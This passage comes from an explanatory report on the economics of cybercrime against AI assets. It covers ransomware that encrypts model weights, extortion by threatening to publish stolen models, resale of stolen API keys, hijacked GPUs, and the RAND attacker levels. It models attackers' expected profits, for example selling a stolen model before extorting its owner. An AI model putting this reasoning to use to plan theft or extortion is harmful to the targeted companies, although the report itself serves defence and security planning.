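The evidence is a single session on one server, and we can't learn anything from it about what a victim would pay. The server may have been a decoy, because Clark mentions that it contained text planted for the intruder to find during an earlier attack.

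Clark estimates that rebuilding one model would cost $75,000 to $500,000 for several training runs and the engineers' time. The estimate is for a model that an ordinary business adapts to its own needs, not a leading developer's flagship. Sysdig sells protection against such attacks, but the range is plausible. Two engineers paid $200,000 a year each would cost $100,000 for three months, before any computing costs.

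Suppose a company keeps three such models on one server and would need $200,000 to rebuild each of them. If it thinks the criminals' key is 70% likely to work, the most it should pay depends on its backups:

| Best copy the company still has | Cost of redoing the lost work | Highest sensible payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | $420,000 |
| Offline backup from a month earlier | $60,000 | $42,000 |
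| Offline backup made after the last training run | $0 | $0 |

The table leaves out business lost while the models are unavailable, which could add a good deal to the first row because retraining takes weeks or months. Backups reduce the attacker's expected income even if only some companies have them. If 48% of victims without a backup would pay a demand of $400,000, the attacker can expect an average of $192,000 from each. If half of all potential victims have complete backups and never pay, the average falls to $96,000.

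Companies with a backup can restore encrypted model files, although Clark writes that they cannot be restored. Finished weights are easier to back up than most business data because they stay the same until the model is retrained, whereas a customer database changes every hour, so yesterday's copy is already incomplete. One copy of the weights is enough if it is on a disconnected drive, since ransomware will also encrypt any backup it can write to. The company also needs a backup of its training data. Without one, if ENCFORGE encrypted both the data and the model, the company would have to collect the data again before it could start retraining.

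Some victims pay a ransom even though they have backups. In Sophos's survey of large organisations, about two-thirds of those whose data was encrypted in an attack used backups to help restore it, and just over half paid a ransom and recovered data, so some must have done both. They may have had backups of only part of their data, or paid to keep stolen copies private.

A victim without a backup should still ask whether the criminals can restore the files. In JADEPUFFER's first campaign, according to Uren, the malware neither stored nor sent the key that it used, so nobody could have recovered the files. The ransom note also gave a Bitcoin address copied from an example in the currency's documentation. A ransom of any size would therefore have been wasted. ENCFORGE corrects the first mistake by encrypting each key so that only the attacker can recover it. But it uses the same contact address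 as the earlier campaign, so a victim who looks the address up will find little reason to trust its owner.

### Threatening to publish a model

Google's threat analysts reported in September 2026 that several extortion groups had stolen proprietary AI material during the second quarter. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026), the groups took models, prompts, source code and research from technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies in North America and Europe, and threatened to publish the material.

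Google gives few details about individual cases and does not name the victims. SiliconANGLE reports that a group stole drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare company and threatened to release both unless the company paid. SecurityBrief describes another case, in which attackers took source code, prompts, model scripts and login secrets from a company that generates media with AI. Because the thieves took several kinds of material in each case, nobody can tell how much of any ransom would have been for the AI.

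Novo Nordisk's case is much better documented, although nearly all the details come from the criminals. It resembles Google's healthcare case, but nothing confirms that they are the same. Information Age's *Ozempic maker Novo Nordisk hit with $US25m ransom* reports that FulcrumSec claimed to have stolen 1.3 terabytes of data, including 1.06 terabytes made up of 33 trained models and 75 datasets. Novo Nordisk confirmed a break-in, but not the theft of any models.

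FulcrumSec admitted that "99% of what these models are capable of is over our heads". That would be a serious problem for anyone selling the models to a stranger. It matters less in extortion, because Novo Nordisk understands its own models and can judge how much their release would harm it.

Novo Nordisk also weakened the threat by announcing the breach itself on 11 June. After that, FulcrumSec could still offer to keep the files secret, but not the break-in. The group complained that the company had negotiated for several weeks and then stopped replying on the day of the announcement, though by the group's own dates the talks had lasted only eight days. It published 264 gigabytes but held back most of the AI material, and said it was looking into private sales.

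FulcrumSec later released the AI material too, including 30 models and 70 datasets, according to Paubox's *Fulcrumsec leaks Novo Nordisk's alleged AI and ML ecosystem*. The group claimed that Chinese buyers had shown considerable interest, but that it would rather publish the data than let one laboratory have it for "a few million dollars". The group's word is the only evidence for these offers.

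If the offers were real, the demand to the owner was perhaps five or ten times what an outsider would pay, but the expected income from each was much closer. At the 15% payment rate for data theft alone, a $25 million demand would bring in $3.75 million on average, and probably less, since few companies pay so much. A thief can try the owner first and sell to someone else if the owner refuses. FulcrumSec gave up the chance to sell when it published. It had told Reuters in June that it preferred publishing to selling because publication did more to discourage future victims from refusing, which is how a gang in Selten's model would reason.

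Companies that pay to keep stolen data private can't verify that the attacker has deleted it. A victim can test a decryption key immediately, but for deletion receives only a promise, or perhaps a video of someone deleting a folder, which doesn't rule out other copies. When police seized the LockBit gang's systems in February 2024, they found data that victims had paid to have deleted.

More recent victims have had similar experiences. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a company that collects market intelligence. Somebody reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a second criminal group turned out to have samples of them and the names of the companies involved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) describes MIP Holdings, a South African technology company that paid a gang called The Gentlemen to delete its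 data. The gang later began listing MIP's clients on its leak site to extort them too. Criminals can also break a promise by accident. Leaked internal chats from the Silent Ransom Group identified several victims that had paid to keep their breaches private.

A victim may not know whether the criminals have the data. In *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2024) model gangs that encrypt files and may also have copied them. They conclude that criminals are likely to claim a theft whether or not it happened, since the claim is easy to make and can raise the ransom. A company with good records of what leaves its network can detect a false claim. A company that can't tell should at least ask for samples of the data.

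Paying criminals not to publish stolen files can be worth more for model weights than for personal records, because weights lose their value quickly. Suppose a stolen model will earn its owner another $3 million before it becomes obsolete in six months, and publication would cost the owner half of that, or $1.5 million. Suppose also that the criminals are 90% likely to publish if the owner refuses to pay. If the owner pays, there is a 50% chance that the files get out eventually, but only a 20% chance that they do so within six months. Only those six months matter for this model, so paying lowers the risk by 70 percentage points and is worth up to $1.05 million. Patient records would stay sensitive for decades, so for the same potential loss, paying would lower the risk by only 40 points and be worth at most $600,000.

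Paying to delay a leak may therefore be worthwhile for a model even when it isn't for medical files. Veeam generally advises against paying but accepts that payment may temporarily reduce the risk of release. Attackers can't extort a company by threatening to release weights it has already published. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, and TeamPCP could threaten only to release the company's unpublished code.

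Backups don't help against a threat to publish stolen data, because the thief still has a copy. A researcher in the Israeli case recommended good backups as the best defence once data has been stolen. That is sound advice against attacks that encrypt data, but the hackers in that case were threatening to publish it.

### Stopping the machines

An attacker can also threaten to keep the victim's computers from working. This threat is effective in ordinary ransomware cases. Veeam (2026) found in the first quarter that business interruption drove payment more strongly than data exposure alone.

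At Nebius's price of $4.50 an hour for each H100, an idle cluster of 1,000 costs $4,500 an hour, or $108,000 a day. The latest median ransom payment reported by Coveware, $400,000, is less than the cost of four idle days. If 50 engineers who cost $100 an hour each also had nothing to do, the loss would more than double during working hours, though most of them could probably work on something else.

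The victim should count only the time that payment would save. Suppose the company can rebuild the cluster's software in seven days without the criminals' help and in three days with it. Paying saves four days, worth $432,000 in GPU time. If the criminals' help has a 70% chance of working, the company should pay at most about $302,000. A company that can rent other GPUs in the meantime will lose little more than the rent, but one that can't find replacements and has customers waiting could lose far more.

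The same calculation is much less favourable to the attacker when the victim rents its GPUs. The cloud provider can return control of the account to its owner, who can delete the hijacked machines and start new ones. If that takes six hours, the idle time costs $27,000. An interrupted training run loses only the progress since the last saved copy, provided the attacker couldn't reach that copy.

An attacker with a stolen API key has even less leverage. If the attacker threatened to run up the bill until the owner paid, the owner would just cancel the key, so the attacker does better to sell the access without alerting the owner.

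There seems to be no publicly documented case of criminals shutting down a GPU cluster and demanding money to restart it. ENCFORGE comes closest, since a service can't run without its model files. Companies may have kept such cases quiet, but criminals who take over GPUs can also make money by mining cryptocurrency or running models on them until the owner notices, and an extortion demand would end that income immediately.

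### Demands for something other than money

In February 2022 Lapsus$, the group that advertised GitHub's code four years later, broke into Nvidia and claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data. Nvidia had limited how fast many of its gaming cards could mine Ethereum, because miners were buying up cards meant for gamers. Lapsus$ threatened to publish files about Nvidia's chips unless the company removed the limit. It later added a demand that Nvidia make its graphics drivers, the software that lets a computer use the card, permanently open source.

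Nvidia confirmed that the attackers had taken employees' login details and some proprietary information, and had begun to leak it. The company did not give in by the deadline. The leaked material included source code for DLSS, which uses AI to sharpen graphics in games. Nvidia published part of its Linux drivers as open source in May 2022, but such a project takes a long time to prepare, and there is no sign that the threat caused it.

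Attackers who demand a change to a product instead of a ransom have no payment to launder, and sanctions on payments may not apply. But they get only a small share of the benefit. If removing the limit earned a miner an extra $1 a day per card, someone with 100 cards would have gained about $20,000 before Ethereum abandoned mining that September. Every other miner with the same cards would also have gained, without taking any risk, and Nvidia would have borne the whole cost of giving up its policy.

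Lapsus$ also reportedly tried to sell a way around the limit for $1 million. That method would have been worthless if Nvidia had met the first demand, so the two plans conflicted. The group may have cared more about attention than about either plan. Criminals who want publicity are hard to bargain with, because a refusal followed by a leak may give them more of it than a quiet payment would.

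## Which assets pay which attackers

Most attackers want money or an advantage over somebody else, and they have many targets to choose from. What each target would bring them helps explain why they attack some AI assets every day and apparently leave others alone.

### Five assets side by side

The table below assumes the theft has succeeded, so it leaves out the chance of failure and the attacker's costs. An asterisk marks a figure that depends on at least one invented or borrowed input.

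| Asset | Resale value | Use value | Extortion value | Holding time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office PC | Cents for control of it, $5 to $50 for its logins | A cent to a few dollars* | $0 to $60* | Days for fresh passwords, often longer for control | Low value per machine |
| Model API key | $28 to $55,000* | Up to $250 a month for one person | Almost nothing | Hours to three weeks | Cancellation and spending caps |
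| 64 H100 GPUs for three days | $0 to $10,600* | $390 to $20,700* | $0 to $3,900* | Hours to days, occasionally months | The attacker needs work for them |
| A company's fine-tuned model | $0 to $25,000* | $0 to $200,000 a year* | $0 to $87,500* | Permanent copy | Backups, and few outside users |
| Weights of a leading model | $0 to $72 million* | Negative to almost $300 million* | $0 to $10.5 million* | Permanent copy, but a lead of only two to ten months | Few users, costly hardware, strong security |

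The lower resale figure for the API key is for a key with a $500 spending cap, and the higher is for the key that cost Jet Night's victim nearly $1 million. Both figures assume that customers pay 10% of the official price and that the thief gets 55% of that, the same share the stolen-card shop paid its suppliers.

The lowest use value for the GPUs comes from the old estimate of mining income, and the highest is Nebius's rental price. Buyers have no reason to pay more than $10,600 for stolen GPUs, because legitimate interruptible machines cost about that much. The extortion figure assumes that the victim owns the GPUs, that one victim in five pays, and that the attacker's help has a 70% chance of working and would save four idle days if it did.

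The resale value of the fine-tuned model is based on the $25,000 asking price for Mistral's code, since no confirmed sale of such a model exists. The use value is based on licence fees for phone-app models. The extortion value is based on Sysdig's estimate that rebuilding a model costs up to $500,000. It assumes that the attacker uses ransomware such as ENCFORGE, that the decryption key is 70% likely to work, and that there is a 25% chance the victim pays, though a company with a good backup would pay nothing.

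The top extortion figure for the leading model is $10.5 million. It assumes that publication would cost the owner $100 million and that paying would lower the risk of publication by 70 percentage points, so the owner should pay at most $70 million. That amount is then multiplied by a 15% chance that the owner pays. The true figure is probably lower, because few companies pay such large sums.

An office PC is worth about the same to most criminals, so its value ranges are narrow. The ranges for leading models' weights run from below zero to hundreds of millions of dollars because the weights' value depends so much on who holds them.

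### RAND's five levels of attacker

In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and five colleagues sorted attacks into five levels of "operational capacity", according to the people, time and money behind each operation:

| Level | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
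| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 people with varied skills | One year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public | Several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

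An insider has much less money than a criminal gang but already has access to the company. RAND puts the two at the same level because defending against either takes a similar investment.

The levels measure what attackers can do, not what they want. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also describes STIX, a standard vocabulary that records an attacker's type, such as criminal or terrorist, separately from their sophistication. Estimating an asset's value to an attacker requires both. An extortion gang and a company's industrial spies may have the same budget, but only the company can use a stolen model in its products.

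RAND also asked experts how likely each level of attacker was to succeed with each of 38 methods. The experts gave amateurs a 40% to 60% chance of exploiting exposed login details, but at most a 20% chance of bribing an employee. They gave level 3 attackers a 60% to 80% chance with either method. These estimates assume an average technology company with basic security, and "success" means getting closer to the weights, not stealing them.

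### Who should try to steal a leading model?

Stealing a leading model would take several steps, and a failure at any of them could end the attempt. Suppose there are five, and that an attacker's chance at each is 10% at level 1, 50% at level 3 and 70% at level 4. These are invented numbers within the range of RAND's scores. Multiplying them gives the chance of completing the theft:

| Attacker | Level | Chance of completing all five steps | Value if the theft succeeds | Expected value before costs |
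|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petty criminal | 1 | 0.001% | $3 million, from a government buyer | $30 |
| Extortion group | 3 | 3.1% | $10.5 million | About $330,000 |
| Rival company | 3 | 3.1% | $220,000 to $300 million | About $7,000 to $9.4 million |
| State | 4 | 17% | $50 million to $300 million | About $8.4 million to $50 million |

A petty criminal would spend more than $30 trying to steal model weights. Even with the weights, they would need to pay about $52,600 a month for GPUs to run them or find a government willing to buy from a stranger. An API key is a much better target because an LLM mixer can sell access through it the same day.

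The extortion group's $330,000 has to cover an operation that may cost up to $1 million and take months. In half a year of ordinary ransomware attacks, the ten-person gang modelled earlier would keep about $750,000 after costs. The gang does better attacking many less protected companies and taking any AI models it finds along with their other files.

The rival company could gain millions if it would otherwise spend $300 million on training. But this estimate leaves out the legal risk, and distillation is a cheaper way to get part of the benefit. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* reports that one campaign to copy a Google model used more than 100 million prompts. At 1,000 tokens per exchange and $10 per million tokens, that would cost about $1 million, which is the maximum budget of a level 3 operation, and would not require a break-in.

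A rival may also gain more from learning how the model was made than from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND levels to the theft of methods for building better AI. It cites an estimate that such methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If a stolen method cut the cost of a $300 million training run by a third, it would save $100 million, and might do so again on the next run, when stolen weights would be out of date.

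Methods are easier to carry than weights, since an employee can remember a method or explain it in a conversation. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and skilled engineers. A thief without these could sell the recipe to someone who has them, but would face the same problems as someone selling a stolen model.

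A state can avoid these problems by using the model itself, and it may already own enough GPUs. Its hackers also have little reason to fear prison if they stay at home, though their government may face sanctions or retaliation.

A state's costs may also be lower than its budget suggests. RAND notes that states reuse tools and access they have already paid for, so one more operation costs them much less than starting from nothing. If a state spends $50 million on tools and uses them in 100 operations, the tools cost an average of $500,000 per operation, and another operation may add only staff time. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year. In 2020, the US Department of Defense alone allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations.

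A level 5 operation is harder to justify. If each step had a 90% chance of success, the whole operation would succeed 59% of the time, so a state that spent the full $1 billion would need to value the model at more than $1.7 billion. Training an equal model would cost less than that, so avoiding the training cost wouldn't justify the theft. A state might still spend the $1 billion to steal a model that could break into other countries' military networks, if nobody would sell it access to one. If a free model could do the same six months later, the state would be paying for a six-month advantage.

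### Ways of profiting that conflict

An attacker can't collect every value in the comparison table from the same asset. They can't keep using stolen GPUs secretly after extorting the owner, because extortion reveals the theft. If they publish a stolen model, nobody has a reason to buy it from them, and its owner has no reason to pay for silence. Each new customer for a stolen API key raises the attacker's hourly income, but also adds to the owner's bill, which makes the owner more likely to cancel the key.

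Attackers try to prolong their access. Help Net Security reports that some intruders created extra accounts to get back in, including one disguised as a tool for reducing the company's bills. An attacker who holds back may still lose out to a greedier one, because others can quickly find the same exposed keys. GBHackers (2025) reports that the security company Entro Labs, as an experiment, deliberately exposed working keys to Amazon's cloud on public websites. Attackers began examining them after 17 minutes on average, and in one case after nine.

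Several thieves may hold the same leaked key. Suppose it gives access to $60,000 of prepaid credit, and one thief uses only $2,000 a day to avoid attention. At that rate, the credit would last a month. If a second thief uses $20,000 a day, the credit runs out in less than three days and the first thief gets only about $5,500 of it. Each thief therefore has a reason to use the key quickly, even though they would earn more as a group by going slowly.

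The best order in which to exploit a stolen asset depends on how fast the value of each use falls and on whether the attacker expects to steal again. For example, someone who steals a copy of a company's fine-tuned model could demand $50,000 from the owner with a 20% chance of payment, which makes the demand worth $10,000 now. If the owner plans to replace the model in ten months, that value falls by about $1,000 a month. A thief who saves $300 a month by using the model gains more by making the demand immediately, while one who saves $2,000 a month gains more by using it quietly first.

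Suppose the thief has no use for the model, but an outsider would pay $3,000 for a copy. Selling before contacting the owner would bring in $13,000 on average. Asking the owner first and selling only after a refusal would bring in $12,400 on average, because the thief would give up the sale in the 20% of cases where the owner pays. A thief who doesn't plan to do this again therefore gains an average of $600 by selling first and cheating the owner.

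A gang that makes the same demand to 100 companies a year has more to lose. If news of the secret sales lowered the chance of payment from 20% to 19%, the gang would lose $50,000 a year. Cheating would still be worthwhile, because one sale per victim would bring in $60,000. If the chance fell to 18%, the gang would lose $100,000 and do better to keep its promises. Publication ranks last in either case because it brings in no money directly.

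### Will criminals give up mining?

The comparison fits much of what criminals do. They resell API keys and extort companies that own specialised models, but there is no documented case of them selling a leading model's weights. ITmedia reports that spies are also interested in companies' own models, and Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* lists government, media and healthcare among the affected industries. Any thefts of leading models' weights by states may have stayed secret.

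Profit doesn't explain every attack. Business Standard reports that cost harvesting, which means running up a victim's AI bill out of malice, was the technique CrowdStrike saw most often in its category for damage to AI systems in the year to June 2026. Some of these cases could be LLMjacking, though, because the victim sees a large bill either way and may not know whether anyone used the answers.

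Google expects criminals to prioritise LLMjacking over cryptojacking, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Infor.pl quotes Google's Jamie Collier as saying that LLMjacking can be seen as the new cryptocurrency mining.

Reselling access through a stolen key can earn a thief more than mining cryptocurrency on stolen GPUs, if the victim has access to expensive models. Suppose a key allows $30,000 of use a day, close to the rate in the METR theft, and lasts three days. If the access is resold at a 90% discount and the thief gets 55% of the proceeds, the thief earns $4,950. Mining on 64 H100s for the same three days might bring in $390.

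Most hacked machines offer no such access. Suppose an attacker has hacked 1,000 servers, and ten of them hold a key like this one. If each server could mine ten cents' worth of coins a day, mining on all of them for 90 days would earn $9,000, compared with $49,500 from the ten keys. A sensible attacker would sell the keys first but could still mine on the other 990. Mining on the ten servers with keys would be a mistake if it led the owner to find the intruder sooner.

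LLMjacking can therefore become more valuable than mining without causing mining to decline. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* says that the cryptojacking market grew by 20% in 2025. This suggests that mining was not already disappearing, though it doesn't contradict a forecast that Google made in November 2026. CrowdStrike reports a 171% rise in cloud-focused crime, but that figure combines mining, credential theft and the abuse of AI models, so it doesn't show whether mining or LLMjacking is growing faster.

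Criminals' own demand for AI could speed up the shift. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems for whole attacks on real targets, but thought they might be moving that way. Systems that run all day would use far more tokens than a criminal who asks occasional questions, which would make stolen access more valuable to keep. But free credits and cheap open-weight models could lower the price of stolen keys. Google's forecast is probably right about which victims criminals will look for first, but its prediction about the total amount of mining is less certain.

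### Which input changes the ranking

The example key earns $4,950. Using 64 GPUs at half capacity for three days is worth about $5,300 at the interruptible price, and a $50,000 demand for a fine-tuned model is worth $10,000. Changing one assumption at a time shows how fragile that order is:

| Assumption | API key | 64 GPUs | Fine-tuned model | Most valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: three days, 90% discount, 20% chance of payment | $4,950 | $5,300 | $10,000 | Model |
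| Access lasts eight hours | $550 | $590 | $10,000 | Model |
| Access lasts three weeks | $34,650 | $37,100 | $10,000 | GPUs |
| Customers get a 50% discount | $24,750 | $5,300 | $10,000 | API key |
| Customers get a 97% discount | $1,485 | $5,300 | $10,000 | Model |
| 2.5% of victims pay | $4,950 | $5,300 | $1,250 | GPUs |
| 48% of victims pay | $4,950 | $5,300 | $24,000 | Model |

Each of the three inputs can change which asset ranks first. Holding time has the largest effect because it ranges from eight hours to three weeks, a factor of 63, while the discounts and payment rates in the table change the attacker's income by a factor of less than 20. Holding time is also the input owners can influence most directly.

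The type of attacker can also change the ranking. The GPU figures apply only to someone who would otherwise have rented the machines. For a criminal who could only use them to mine cryptocurrency, three weeks at half capacity would bring in about $1,400, and the GPUs would never rank first. The table also leaves out the chance of failure. If attempts to steal the model succeed one time in ten and attempts to steal the key succeed half the time, the key is worth about $2,475 per attempt in the starting case and the model $1,000.

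### What to spend on security

Attackers' likely profits help predict how often they will attack, and the victim's possible loss determines how much it is worth spending to stop them. A company that considers only one of these may protect the wrong asset.

Suppose an ordinary business has an API key and one fine-tuned model, and a thief has a 20% chance each year of stealing the key and using $100,000 of access. A $500 spending cap would reduce the expected loss from $20,000 a year to $100, and might cost nothing to set. If ransomware has a 5% chance each year of destroying the model, which costs $200,000 to rebuild, an offline backup saves almost $10,000 a year. But if the chance of a state stealing the model is one in 100,000 a year, complete protection from states would save only $2 a year.

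If a state has a 2% chance each year of stealing a leading AI developer's weights, and the theft would cost the developer $1 billion, preventing it is worth up to $20 million a year to the developer. Harm to the public could justify spending more, but the developer may not do so unless a law requires it or the government helps pay.

Some developers aim lower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one that promised security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" at certain levels of danger. SL 2 (security level 2) should stop most level 2 attackers, who spend up to $10,000. By the estimates above, the attackers with the most to gain from stealing the weights of leading models can spend $10 million. The paper also criticises RAND's definition for saying that such security will "likely" work without giving a probability. This matters because a defence that stops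 60% of attacks lets through eight times as many as one that stops 95%.

Leading developers still need protection from amateurs, even though an amateur would struggle to make money from the weights, because publishing them requires neither a buyer nor GPUs. If 1,000 amateurs each have a one-in-100,000 chance of stealing and publishing a model, there is about a 1% chance that one will succeed. If publication would cost the owner $100 million, stopping all of them is worth about $1 million to the owner.

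Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say guarding methods against states may require isolated buildings, government-style background checks, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of this may be impossible without government help. They suggest a developer could reasonably choose level 4 protection for its weights and level 2 for its methods if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

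For API keys and rented GPUs, quick detection is often a better investment than trying to stop every theft. Quick detection matters especially when a company first adopts AI. LB.ua reports that Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, considers this a good time for hackers to hide, because companies don't yet know how much AI they will use. A company could start with low spending limits and raise them as it learns its normal usage.

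RAND notes that once a model is public, there is no value in guarding particular copies of it. A business that runs an open-weight model should spend its money on protecting the GPUs, the customers' data and any private changes it has made to the model.
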